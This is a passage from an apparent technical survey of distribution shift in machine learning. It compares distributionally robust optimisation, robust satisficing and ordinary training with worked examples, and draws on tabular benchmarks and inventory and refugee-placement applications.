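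To handle shift, these methods must average over possible targets. Shapiro and colleagues describe an earlier method, Bayesian risk optimisation, that applies a risk measure to the posterior and suits this purpose. The hospital in the earlier example started with a uniform prior on group 2's share and then saw 4 group 2 patients among 20 target cases. The posterior mean of the share was 0.227, and averaging favoured model A. If the hospital instead compares losses at the 95th percentile of the posterior, where the share is about 0.385, model A still has the lower loss, at 0.215 against 0.219. At the 99th percentile, the share is about 0.46 and model B has the lower loss, at 0.223 against 0.238. Both calculations use the same prior and the same 20 cases, so the different result comes from the percentile, which only the hospital can choose.

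## Do real shifts resemble the worst case?

The value of preparing for the worst case depends on how often something close to it happens. Model B's loss is 0.075 higher than model A's when the target has the same mix of groups as the training data, and 0.15 lower when every target case comes from group 2. If these were the only possible targets, B would have the lower average loss only if the second came up more than a third of the time.

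Shifts may instead consist of many small changes, some raising a model's loss and others lowering it. In that case, the effects mostly cancel out, and protection against the worst case is rarely worth its drawbacks. Most of the evidence on which description is right comes from tabular data, such as census records, where each row is a case and each column a variable.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy into X and Y|X

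A drop in accuracy usually has both X shift and Y|X shift behind it. Cai and colleagues separate the two by comparing outcomes only for inputs that occur in both populations. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of the input in the training and target distributions, they define a shared distribution $S$ with density

$$s(x)\ \propto\ \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is small wherever either density is small. Let $L_P(x)$ and $L_Q(x)$ be the model's average loss on input $x$ in the training and target populations. The total increase in loss is then the sum of three steps:

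$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[L_P]-\mathbb E_P[L_P]}_{X\text{ shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[L_Q]-\mathbb E_S[L_P]}_{Y|X\text{ shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_Q[L_Q]-\mathbb E_S[L_Q]}_{X\text{ shift}}.$$

Here is an invented example with two kinds of people.

| | Share in training | Share in target | Loss in training | Loss in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Older | 20% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.30 |

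The shared distribution is half younger and half older. The loss rises from 0.12 in training to 0.15 on the shared distribution, then to 0.225 on the shared distribution with the target's outcomes, and then to 0.27 on the target. The middle step accounts for 0.075 of the total increase of 0.15, so Y|X shift explains half of it.

If the first step is largest, the remedy is reweighting; if the second, new variables or new target data; and if the third, labelled examples of the inputs that were rare in training.

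In practice the densities are unknown, so the method trains a classifier to predict whether an input came from the training or the target population. With equally many cases from each, the method weights each training case in proportion to the predicted probability that it came from the target population, and each target case in proportion to the predicted probability that it came from the training population. Inputs that clearly belong to one population therefore count very little in the comparison.

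The split depends on which mix is used to compare outcomes. In the example, Y|X shift would account for 40% of the increase if outcomes were compared on the training mix, and 60% if they were compared on the target mix. The split also depends on which variables the data contain, because a change in an unrecorded variable looks like a change in Y|X.

### Which shifts occur in tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to census and traffic data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They attributed the drop in accuracy mainly to Y|X shift in 80% of the 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Elsewhere in the paper they give a slightly different figure, with Y|X shift explaining more than half of the drop in 87% of the pairs.

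The table shows seven pairs they studied closely. The last column measures how well a model's accuracy on the training distribution predicts its accuracy on the target, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), across 22 methods with 200 settings each.

| Prediction task | Training and target | Drop in accuracy, points | Due to Y\|X shift | Predictability ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
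| Moving house | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trip length | New York City, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 and 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income (artificial shift) | Mostly younger, mostly older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

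When X shift dominates, a model that does well on the training distribution usually does well on the target. This is much less reliable under strong Y|X shift, so choosing a model by testing on held-out training data may lead to the wrong choice.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables make Y|X shift common in tabular data. The course lecture *Week 2* (2025) gives rents as an example. A one-bedroom apartment costs \$3,075 a month on average in Manhattan and \$1,050 in Pittsburgh, so a model that predicts rent from only the number of bedrooms can't be right in both. In images, the pixels usually contain most of the information needed to identify the object, which leaves less room for Y|X shift.

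The Puerto Rico case supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues searched for the kinds of people whose outcomes differed most between California and Puerto Rico, and found that they were college-educated people in occupations such as business and education. They guessed that language was the reason and added a variable for English proficiency, which reduced the drop in accuracy from about 10 points to about 2. The same variable brought no significant improvement when the target was South Dakota. When they added 250 labelled cases from Puerto Rico to the training data, cases from the group they had identified helped more than cases chosen at random.

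These findings don't show that Y|X shift dominates everywhere, because the 80% refers only to pairs with a large drop and all the data are about economics or traffic. Liu and colleagues also found little Y|X shift in several older benchmarks when moving from the largest to the smallest demographic group, for instance from white men to non-white women. In their own data, X shift was prominent only when the target was the same place in a later year, which is a common way to use a model. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) describes a newer benchmark, TabReD, whose creators argue that all tabular data change over time and that tests should split the data by date.

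### Robust methods against ordinary ones

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) was an early large comparison of robust and ordinary methods on tabular data. It tested 19 methods on 15 tasks in areas such as health, finance and education. The drop in accuracy for a well-tuned ordinary model ranged from 1.3 points, for predicting income in a new region, to 34.5 points, for predicting whether students at a new school would answer the next question correctly. Robust methods sometimes reduced the drop, but they had lower accuracy on the training distribution, and no method consistently beat the ordinary ones.

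Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on the target, pooled across 15 tasks. An easy task tends to be easy in both populations, which produces a correlation even if the ranking of methods changes within each task. Their result can therefore be consistent with the weak links in the table above.

DRO was competitive on three of the seven pairs that Liu and colleagues chose and did worse on the other four. Tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, did well on the target in six of the seven. But their accuracy fell about as much as other methods' did, so their advantage probably came from fitting the training distribution better.

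This comparison was partly unfair to DRO because the DRO methods used neural networks, which often do worse than trees on tabular data, so the networks may account for part of the gap. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, separated the effects of model class and ambiguity set by analysing 10,000 DRO models. The analysis compared trees, linear models and neural networks, several distances and radii, and different ways of choosing the settings. Model class mattered far more than the ambiguity set. The effect of the ambiguity set was also inconsistent, and could differ between predicting income and predicting insurance coverage.

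*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the 2024 revision of Liu and colleagues' study, covers 5 data sets and 60,000 configurations, and its main findings are similar. Y|X shift was the most common kind, robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and model class and tuning affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius did.

This is strong evidence against using DRO as a general-purpose improvement for tabular data. It is weaker evidence against the worst-case objective itself, because the results also depend on how each method's settings are chosen. Liu and colleagues normally chose them on held-out training data. When they chose them on data from Puerto Rico instead, DRO's accuracy there improved substantially. Tree ensembles also improved, so knowledge of the target helps ordinary methods too.

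### The worst case and fifty real states

DRO could fail to help because its worst case does not resemble the real targets. Namkoong tested this by training a DRO model on California data and extracting the worst-case distribution it was trained against. Even a model trained on California had low accuracy on that distribution, which did not match the distributions of the real states.

A small example shows how such a mismatch can arise. Suppose that a population consists of two equally large kinds of people, and that a model predicts correctly for 80% of each. In the target population, it predicts correctly for 65% of the first kind and 90% of the second, so its error rate rises from 20% to 22.5%. The total variation distance between the two populations is 0.125, and the worst distribution at that distance has an error rate of 32.5%. The real shift is much milder because it lowers the model's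 accuracy on one kind of person and raises it on the other, while the worst case includes only changes that increase the error rate.

Namkoong then trained tree ensembles to predict who had public health insurance, using the worst-case distribution from a Kullback–Leibler ball. The 50 targets were other states and territories. The lowest accuracy among the 50 improved, so the worst case did contain something useful about the hardest target, but accuracy over the targets as a whole fell a lot.

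One can also build the ambiguity set from observed shifts. For the move from Nebraska to Louisiana, Namkoong allowed only some variables to change, including income, whose relation to insurance coverage had changed most. The results varied greatly depending on which variables could change. A worst case limited to the right variables may therefore work well, but choosing them requires knowing about the shift.

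### Many small random changes

Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, start from the opposite assumption, that shifts are random and dense. They call a shift sparse if it affects only part of the process that generates the data, as covariate shift does, and dense if it affects every part a little. For example, when several teams repeat an experiment with the same instructions, many small unintended differences between them may change the results.

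To model this, divide the population into $m$ equally likely bins. For each data set $k$, draw a random positive weight $W_j^k$ for every bin, multiply the bin's probability by its weight and rescale:

$$P^k(E)=\sum_{j=1}^m P^0(E\cap I_j)\,\frac{W_j^k}{\bar W^k}.$$

$P^0$ is the target distribution, $I_j$ is the $j$th bin, $E$ is any event and $\bar W^k$ is the average weight. The data set is then an ordinary random sample from $P^k$. The bins divide inputs and outcomes jointly, so the distributions of both X and Y|X change. The bins don't correspond to groups anyone could name.

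The main result is a central limit theorem for distributions. Take any quantity $\phi$ that one can compute for each case, such as income or the loss of a model. If there are many bins, and many more cases than bins, then the average of $\phi$ in data set $k$ satisfies

$$\sqrt m\,\Big(\hat{\mathbb E}^k[\phi]-\mathbb E^0[\phi]\Big)\ \approx\ N\big(0,\ \sigma_k^2\,\mathrm{Var}_0(\phi)\big),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the weights divided by their squared mean. The error is approximately normal and centred on zero, and the same number $\sigma_k^2/m$ gives the strength of the shift for every quantity. If $\sigma_k^2=1$ and $m=400$, a quantity with a standard deviation of 1 will typically be off by 0.05. This is the sampling error one would expect with 400 cases, but here it remains with a million.

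The theorem also gives the correlation between the errors of different data sets. If two states tend to deviate from the target in the same direction on one quantity, they tend to do so on every quantity.

The theorem shows how far a random shift is from the worst case. A random reweighting of this kind has a Pearson divergence of about $\sigma_k^2$ from the original distribution. The worst reweighting at that distance raises the average loss by $\sigma_k$ standard deviations of the loss, while a random one typically changes it by $\sigma_k/\sqrt m$ standard deviations, up or down. If we treat model A's losses as error rates and set $\sigma_k^2=0.25$ and $m=100$, the worst case raises its error rate from 0.130 to 0.298, while a random shift of the same size typically leaves it between 0.113 and 0.147.

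Whether real shifts resemble the worst case therefore depends largely on how many independent changes they combine. With 100 changes, the worst-case damage is ten times the typical damage, and with 10,000 it is a hundred times. A shift with only a few independent causes can come much closer to the worst case.

The random model also produces Y|X shift. The average outcome in a group of similar people shifts by a random amount, whose variance is $\sigma_k^2/m$ times the variance of the outcome within the group, divided by the group's share of the population. If $\sigma_k^2/m=1/400$ and everyone has a 50% chance of the outcome, the rate typically moves by 2.5 percentage points in the whole population and by 7.9 in a group that makes up a tenth of it. Under this model, Y|X shift occurs everywhere and is largest in small groups with unpredictable outcomes.

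### Evidence from genes and incomes

Jeong and Rothenhäusler first looked for random shifts in gene-expression data from 450 donors and 44 kinds of tissue. They treated each tissue as a separate data set and measured how strongly the activity of two genes varied together in each tissue, for 1,000 random pairs of genes. The model predicts that if two tissues have correlated shifts, the points for all the pairs lie near a line. A straight line explained 71% of the variation in one comparison of tissues and 2% in another. Differences from the brain cortex also followed a normal distribution, as the theorem predicts.

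The pattern fits the model well, and Jeong and Rothenhäusler know of no other shift model that implies it. But tissues differ for systematic biological reasons, and some share donors. The evidence shows that many small differences can behave like random draws in a data set with thousands of genes, but a hospital's patients or a state's incomes may not shift in the same way.

The income test is closer to ordinary machine learning. Jeong and Rothenhäusler trained tree ensembles to predict the logarithm of income, first on California data alone and then with more and more data from Puerto Rico. The targets were the other states, for which they used the inputs but not the incomes. They compared three ways of weighting the training cases:

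1. Give every case the same weight.
2. Give each person a weight according to how much more common such inputs are in the target, as one would under covariate shift.
3. Give one weight to all Californians and another to all Puerto Ricans.

For the third method, they chose the two weights so that the weighted mix matched the target's shares of about 500 occupations as closely as possible:

$$\min_{w_{\mathrm{CA}}+w_{\mathrm{PR}}=1}\ \sum_{\ell}\big(s_\ell^{\text{target}}-w_{\mathrm{CA}}\,s_\ell^{\mathrm{CA}}-w_{\mathrm{PR}}\,s_\ell^{\mathrm{PR}}\big)^2,$$

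where $s_\ell$ is the share of people in occupation $\ell$. Under the random model, a mix that comes close to the target on these shares should also come close on quantities one can't observe there, including the relation between inputs and income.

When the target was Texas, adding some Puerto Rican data lowered the error of all three methods. With more of it, the error of the first two rose again, while the third's stayed low. When the target was Washington, Puerto Rican data raised the error of the first two methods from the start, and the third gave those data a weight close to zero. The other states resembled one of these two cases.

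The Texas pattern is what one would expect from averaging random errors. Suppose two sources have independent shifts, and using each source alone gives error variances of 1 and 4. Giving the second source a weight of 0.2 lowers the variance from 1 to 0.8, because the errors partly cancel. A weight of 0.5 raises it to 1.25, and a weight of 0.8 to 2.6.

The test supports the random model as a guide to combining data sources. It is weaker evidence on the dispute with DRO, because none of the three methods minimises a worst case. Puerto Rico is also a questionable example of dense random change. In the study by Liu and colleagues, adding English proficiency removed most of the drop in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico, which suggests one large cause rather than thousands of small ones.

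### Placing refugees when conditions keep changing

Random shifts over time make old data less useful, which is a problem when outcomes take years to observe. *Learning under random distributional shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2023) studies algorithms that help assign refugees and asylum seekers to places within a country by predicting how well each family would do in each place. Long-term outcomes matter most, but by the time officials have observed them, the economy may have changed.

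Let $X$ be a person's background, $Y_1$ an early outcome and $Y_2$ the later one that matters. Bansak and colleagues compare three strategies:

1. Predict $Y_2$ from $X$ with data on an older cohort.
2. Predict $Y_1$ from $X$ with data on a more recent cohort, and use it as a stand-in for $Y_2$.
3. Learn from the older cohort how $Y_2$ depends on $X$ and $Y_1$, use this to fill in the missing $Y_2$ for the recent cohort, and then predict the filled-in values from $X$.

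In this model, the probabilities of the outcomes change at random from one period to the next, with no tendency to rise or fall. If an event has probability $p$ in one period, its probability in the next has variance $\kappa p(1-p)$, where $\kappa$ is the strength of the shift. A Dirichlet process with concentration parameter $\alpha$ has the same variance when $\kappa=1/(1+\alpha)$, so the model represents change over time much as a Bayesian represents uncertainty about a distribution.

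With unlimited data, the squared errors of the first and third strategies are approximately

$$\kappa\,\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(Y_2\mid X)]+K\qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa\,\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(Y_2\mid X,Y_1)]+K.$$

The term $K$ comes from the most recent shift, which no strategy can avoid. If $\kappa=0.04$, and knowing the early outcome reduces the variance of the later one from 0.25 to 0.10, the first term falls from 0.010 to 0.004. The second strategy also has an error that remains even without a shift, because the early outcome is an imperfect stand-in for the later one.

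Bansak and colleagues tested the three strategies on asylum seekers in the Netherlands and on an early-childhood programme in the United States. In both cases, the third strategy had a substantially lower squared error than the other two. The gain comes from using recent data well, without any protection against a worst case.

The assumption that shifts have no direction also helps explain why ERM is hard to beat. If the target equals the training distribution plus a random change with mean zero, the average target is the training distribution. By the lemma on averaging, every model's expected loss on the target equals its loss on the training distribution. Apart from sampling error, ERM therefore selects the model with the lowest expected loss on the target, however strong the shift is. In the running example, this is model A. The argument fails if there is a steady trend, such as an ageing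 population, that the model doesn't account for.

*When Shift Happens* (2026) offers another explanation for ERM's good results, based on hidden confounding, where unrecorded variables affect both the inputs and the outcome. It also discusses evidence that models do better under shift when they use all available variables, including those that don't cause the outcome. The English-proficiency result is consistent with this evidence, since it came from adding information to the model.

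### Insurance against rare shifts

A defender of DRO can object that these comparisons mostly score average accuracy on shifts that have already happened, whereas people choose a robust method to protect themselves against a rare disaster. In this spirit, *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* recommends DRO when the target population is unseen during training, and uses a real example of customers leaving a company.

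The objection is right that benchmarks can miss rare, disastrous shifts. If one deployment in 1,000 meets such a shift, 169 independent pairs have an 84% chance of including none. Real pairs often share a state or a year, so they contain less information than independent ones. Good average results for ERM therefore don't rule out a serious risk.

But some of the evidence concerns bad cases. Namkoong also compared methods by their accuracy in the worst state and found DRO unreliable on that measure too. The defenders' best evidence is the improvement in the worst of 50 target states for public health insurance, but it came with a large loss elsewhere. The worst of 50 ordinary states is also much less extreme than a disaster, so even this result leaves the claim about rare shifts mostly untested.

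The loss that model B adds in the usual case also matters. Suppose that a target made up entirely of group 2 has a probability of 1% and nothing else changes. Model B then raises the loss by 0.075 in 99 cases out of 100 and lowers it by 0.15 in the other. To prefer B, we would have to weight each unit of loss in the rare case about 50 times as heavily as in the usual one. That could be reasonable if the rare case means many deaths and the usual one a few unnecessary tests, but it is hard to justify for predicting incomes.

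Training against a worst case made up of the model's own mistakes may offer little protection against a new disease or a change in the law. The argument for DRO as insurance is more convincing when people know which bad case to expect. Namkoong regards DRO as useful when the real shifts are easy to describe, as with fairness across demographic groups, and gives the example of an auto-complete service. If the service works badly for a minority of users, some of them will leave. The next round of training data will then contain fewer of them, so the service will get worse for those who remain. Ordinary training therefore helps to bring about the bad case. In earlier work by Namkoong and co-workers, DRO kept performance more even across groups over time.

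## How much must be known about the shift in advance?

Preparing for a particular bad case requires information that the training data don't contain. Wang and colleagues warn that good performance is not guaranteed when the prior or radius is arbitrary.

### Why training data can't settle the matter

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) argue in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that success under shift depends on which rules the learning algorithm favours by default. In their example, a network learns to tell cats from dogs using images whose top-left pixel is always red. Two rules fit these images perfectly. One identifies the animal correctly whatever the pixel's colour. The other is right when the pixel is red and wrong otherwise, so it would misclassify every new image with a yellow pixel. More training images with a red pixel wouldn't help to choose between the two rules.

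A Bayesian learner can favour one answer for an unseen input only if its prior favours some rules over others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) shows that if the prior gives equal weight to every possible rule, the posterior treats all answers for an unseen input as equally likely. With two possible answers, each has a probability of one half, however many other inputs the training data cover.

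Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a limit on every test that uses only training data, including cross-validation. Take two candidate rules whose predictions typically differ by $\varepsilon$ on the training inputs, and $n$ outcomes with normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For at least one of the candidates, the probability that the test recognises it when it is the true one is at most

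$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\sigma=1$, the limit is 52% for 100 cases and 69% for 10,000. Outside the range of the training inputs, the two rules can differ by any amount.

The simplest experiment used a sine wave. A network trained on inputs from $-\pi$ to $\pi$ had an average relative error of 0.3% in that range and 156% between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. When the network received the sine and cosine of the input instead of the input itself, its error was 0.3% in both ranges. The training cases were the same, but the second version built in the assumption that the pattern repeats.

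Some plausible assumptions about the shift are too weak to guarantee a low error rate. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies learners that have labelled training data and unlabelled target inputs. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes one of these theorems, which shows that a learner can have an error rate above one half with high probability even when there is no Y|X shift and the input distributions are close by a standard measure.

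Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, call learning from training data under an arbitrary unknown shift "hopeless" in general. But people often know something about the shift or the true rule. For example, Aaronson and colleagues prove a guarantee for rules that use only a few features. It requires the features used by the true rule and the learned rule to have the same joint distribution in training and in the target, but all other features can change without limit. A classifier that ignores the top-left pixel would keep its accuracy when that pixel turns yellow, provided that the features it needs keep the same joint distribution.

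### A tolerable loss instead of a radius

Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing, a method that Long, Sim and Zhou proposed in 2023. Its user chooses a tolerable loss $\tau$ on the training data instead of a radius. The method then looks for the model whose loss rises most slowly above $\tau$ as the distribution moves away from the sample:

$$\min_{\theta,\;k\ge0}\ k\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(\theta,Q')\le\tau+k\,d_W(Q',\hat P_n)\ \text{ for every distribution } Q'.$$

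The smallest possible $k$, written $k_\tau$, is called the fragility. The condition applies to every distribution, not just those within a ball, but it allows higher losses on more distant ones.

In the running example, we can measure distance by the change in group 2's share. Model A has a training loss of 0.130, and its loss rises by 0.30 per unit of distance. Model B has a training loss of 0.205, and its loss rises by 0.05 per unit. If $\tau$ is between 0.130 and 0.205, only A meets the condition on the training data. Once the user tolerates a loss of 0.205, B also meets it, and satisficing selects B because it is less fragile.

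Satisficing can also help in the earlier example where DRO selected the same model as ERM. Every training case was $z=1$, and the loss was $|1-\theta z|$. With $\tau=1/3$, satisficing selects $\theta=2/3$, which has zero loss if every target case is $z=1.5$. But if every target case is $z=0.5$, its loss is 0.67, compared with 0.50 for ERM.

### Bounds on the target loss

Li and colleagues' bounds for robust satisficing, ERM and DRO have the same form. All three contain a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$ and the gap $J_P-J_Q$ between the lowest achievable losses. The table gives the terms that differ.

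| Method | Sensitivity to shift | Cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | $L\,d_W(P,Q)$ | 0 |
| DRO | $L\max\{0,\,d_W(P,Q)-r\}$ | $\Lambda_r$ |
| Robust satisficing | $k_\tau\,d_W(P,Q)$ | $\tau$ minus the lowest training loss |

$\Lambda_r$ is how much the loss of the best model for the training distribution rises on the worst distribution within distance $r$. DRO reduces the distance counted in the bound, while satisficing reduces the loss per unit of distance, since $k_\tau$ is never larger than $L$. Either method has a smaller upper bound than ERM only if it reduces the sensitivity term by more than it adds in the last column. Its actual loss may still be higher than ERM's, because these are only upper bounds.

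### When the size is known but not the direction

To compare DRO and satisficing fairly, Li and colleagues give both the same information. If the modeller knows the size of the shift, DRO uses it as the radius, and satisficing sets $\tau$ to the ERM model's highest possible loss within that distance of the sample. Both methods then give up the same performance for robustness, apart from sampling error. DRO's sensitivity term is zero because the target lies within the radius, but satisficing still has a term of $k_\tau r$. DRO therefore has the smaller bound in large samples.

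In the running example, if group 2's share has risen by at most 0.25, model A's highest possible loss is 0.205. DRO with a radius of 0.25 selects A. Satisficing with $\tau=0.205$ selects B, although A has the lower loss for every share up to 40%. Satisficing prefers B because its condition also covers target distributions well beyond the known limit.

Li and colleagues tested this result on a seller who orders two products before knowing demand. Average demand in the training distribution is 50 for each product, and the seller can order at most 105 units in total. An unsold unit costs 1, while a missed sale costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2. For each size of shift, they moved average demand in 500 random directions. The DRO ball contained only normal distributions with different means, because an unrestricted Wasserstein ball would make DRO the same as ERM for this loss.

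DRO did better overall than satisficing at every size of shift. Satisficing did worse overall than ERM, and much worse for large shifts. DRO ordered more of product 2, which helped if demand for that product rose but could hurt if demand rose mainly for product 1. For large shifts, the gains were bigger than the losses because missed sales of product 2 are so expensive. DRO's advantage over ERM came largely from these unequal costs, so it might not have that advantage in a problem with equal costs.

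### When the direction is known but not the size

Now suppose that the modeller knows which way the population is moving and has to guess how far. DRO uses the distance to the guessed target as its radius, and satisficing sets $\tau$ to the ERM model's loss on that target. Apart from sampling error, satisficing has the lower cost of robustness, because DRO also prepares for shifts in every other direction. Satisficing has the lower sensitivity too if

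$$\frac{\text{guessed distance}}{\text{true distance}}\;\le\;1-\frac{k_\tau}{L}.$$

If $k_\tau$ is 60% of $L$, for example, the guess must be at most 40% of the true distance. So satisficing has the smaller bound when the guess is far too low. If the guess is at least as large as the true distance, DRO's bound has no sensitivity term but a larger robustness term, and either method may have the smaller bound. DRO does better if the known direction is the worst one, because it prepares for the worst case.

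In a second test with the two products, the true shift size was 16, and the guesses ranged from a third of that to four times that. When demand rose mainly for product 2, both robust methods could beat ERM if the guess was far too low, and satisficing was sometimes the better of the two, but DRO was better if the guess was too high. When demand rose mainly for product 1, satisficing became much worse than ERM as the guess increased, and DRO also did worse than ERM when the guess was far too high.

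The larger application has ten stores that order stock in advance. Once they know demand, they can ship goods to each other or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Average demand is 20 per store in the training data and higher in the target. The shift has size 4, or about 1.3 units per store if spread evenly. Li and colleagues varied the price of the initial order from 5 to 20.

If the guess was too low, both robust methods generally had lower costs than ERM, which ordered too little. Satisficing was cheaper than DRO when the guess was far too low. If the guess was too high, satisficing kept ordering more stock and could cost more than ERM. DRO's result depended on the price. At 5 per unit, it ordered so much that emergency orders almost disappeared and any further stock was wasted, so it cost substantially more than both other methods. At 20 per unit, it ordered more cautiously and could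 be cheaper than satisficing. Satisficing generally had lower costs than DRO at the 95th percentile, which may matter more to a firm worried about very bad days.

In both applications, the methods were given the true direction of the shift and the correct family of distributions. The experiments are therefore good evidence about the value of partial knowledge, but a real seller may also be wrong about the direction.

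### Setting the radius

The table lists common ways to choose the radius, prior or set, and how well each works if all the available data come from the training distribution.

| Source of the choice | What it sets | With data from the training distribution only |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration bound | Radius | Covers sampling error but not shift |
| Bootstrap | Radius | Covers sampling error but not shift |
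| Cross-validation | Radius or strength of the prior | Favours whatever suits the training distribution |
| Past shifts | Prior or radius | Not available |
| Expert judgement | Prior, radius or set | Possible, but the data can't confirm it |
| Group labels | Set | Works for new mixtures of the same groups |

Concentration bounds, such as the formula of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, give a radius that shrinks slowly in high dimension. The radius may also depend on unknown constants, as *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out.

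The bootstrap estimates the radius from the data instead. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) uses a procedure of this kind:

1. Draw a new sample from the training cases, with replacement.
2. Measure its distance from the original sample.
3. Repeat many times and choose a radius that covers, say, 95% of the distances.

For the group mix in the running example, the bootstrap radius is about 0.019 with 1,000 training cases and 0.006 with 10,000. Both are far too small to include a balanced target, which is at a distance of 0.4, and the radius keeps shrinking as the data accumulate.

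Cross-validation on held-out training cases will choose a radius below 0.3, and therefore model A, because A has a loss of about 0.130 on those cases and model B about 0.205. More held-out cases will only make this choice more certain, since they also come from the training distribution. A few labelled cases from the target would be more useful for tuning, as the tests with Puerto Rican data showed.

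One can also train a model to predict a suitable radius from features of a data set. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that the DRO certificate is then valid at least as often as the predicted radius is large enough. The same reasoning would apply to a shifted target, but one would have to train the model on earlier shifts and assume that the next one is similar.

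### Using past shifts and expert judgement

Suppose that group 2 makes up 5%, 12%, 15%, 23% and 45% of the patients at five other hospitals, an average of 20%. A Bayesian whose prior has this mean expects a loss of 0.160 from model A and 0.210 from model B, and chooses A. A DRO user who wants to cover all five hospitals needs a radius of 0.35 and chooses B. If the next hospital is no more likely than the others to have the largest share, this radius covers it with probability 5/6. Raising that probability to 95% by covering every past share would require data from 19 hospitals.

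Expert knowledge also leaves room for disagreement about the target population. Sutter and colleagues consider a heart disease study with too many older men, where the researchers know that the average age in the general population is between 40 and 45. Their method finds the reweighting of the training data that meets this condition with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original data. It then applies DRO over a small ball around the reweighted distribution to allow for sampling error. The guarantee holds for the population given by this reweighting, but the true target may be farther from the training data.

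An expert might know that group 2 makes up between 30% and 50% of the target. The smallest reweighting from a starting share of 10% gives a share of 30%, which favours model A. A uniform prior over the range has a mean of 40%, where the two models tie. Min-max over the range optimises for a share of 50% and selects model B. The three approaches can therefore lead to different choices from the same correct information.

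When the size of the shift is unknown, one can instead ask how large it would have to be to change the decision. *The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) defines a score for this, $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence that overturns a finding. The score falls from 1 towards 0 as the required shift grows. The shift can be limited to one variable, such as group membership.

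In the running example, the preference for A disappears when group 2's share reaches 40%. The shift from 10% to 40% has a divergence of 0.31, which gives a score of 0.73. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating scores above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but they add that the threshold should depend on the shifts one expects. The score therefore makes it easier to judge stability, but the user must still consider which shifts are likely.

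### Using group labels

Group labels are an exception to the rule that training data can't help with shift. A model's loss within group 2 doesn't depend on how common the group is, so we can use held-out training cases to find which model does best on its worst group. About 100 of 1,000 held-out cases belong to group 2, and an estimated error rate of 40% in that group has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The estimate is accurate enough to be useful, but much less accurate than the one for the whole sample.

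A list of groups covers only shifts that are new mixtures of those groups. Someone also has to decide which characteristics define a group and record them. Recording them may be expensive or, for sensitive characteristics, illegal.

### How the prior and the formula affect Bayesian DRO

*Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* separates the effects of errors in the parameters from those of errors in the formula. It allows a worst-case change to the posterior, and another to the data distribution that the formula gives for each parameter value, known as the likelihood. Let $m(\omega)$ and $s(\omega)$ be the mean and standard deviation of the cost if the parameters are $\omega$. With half the Pearson divergence as the measure, and small limits $a$ on changes to the posterior and $b$ on changes to the likelihood, the worst-case cost is approximately

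$$\mathbb E_\pi[m(\omega)]+\sqrt{2a}\;\mathrm{SD}_\pi[m(\omega)]+\sqrt{2b}\;\mathbb E_\pi[s(\omega)].$$

The middle term comes from uncertainty about the parameters, and it disappears as the data accumulate and the posterior narrows. The last term remains, because costs usually vary even if one knows the parameters exactly. So more data can correct a poor prior on the parameters, but they don't make the decision less sensitive to an error in the formula.

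A pricing problem illustrates the effect. At a price of $p$ dollars, demand has a mean of $5-0.5p$ and a standard deviation of 3. Expected revenue is highest at a price of \$5, where it is \$12.50. The standard deviation of revenue from random demand alone is $3p$, or \$15 at that price. Lowering the price to \$4 reduces this standard deviation to \$12 and expected revenue by only \$0.50. Learning the parameters exactly would remove the middle term but leave these standard deviations unchanged. DRO was most useful against errors in the posterior when the posterior was wide, because it then made revenue much less sensitive to those errors at little cost.

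Under distribution shift, even the middle term shrinks only if the data are informative about the target. With a uniform prior on group 2's share of the target, model A's expected loss has a standard deviation of 0.087. Observing 4 patients from group 2 among 20 target cases reduces that standard deviation to 0.026. A million more training cases would not reduce it unless the statistical model links the group shares in the training and target populations.

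### What a wrong choice costs

One possible mistake is to leave out a group. In the running example, suppose that half of the target patients belong to group 1 and half to a third group that nobody listed, on which A has a loss of 0.30 and B has a loss of 0.60.

| Mistake | True share of group 2 | Choice | Loss the user expected or took as a limit | Actual loss | Loss of the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
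| Prior mean of 10% | 50% | A | 0.130 | 0.250 | 0.225 |
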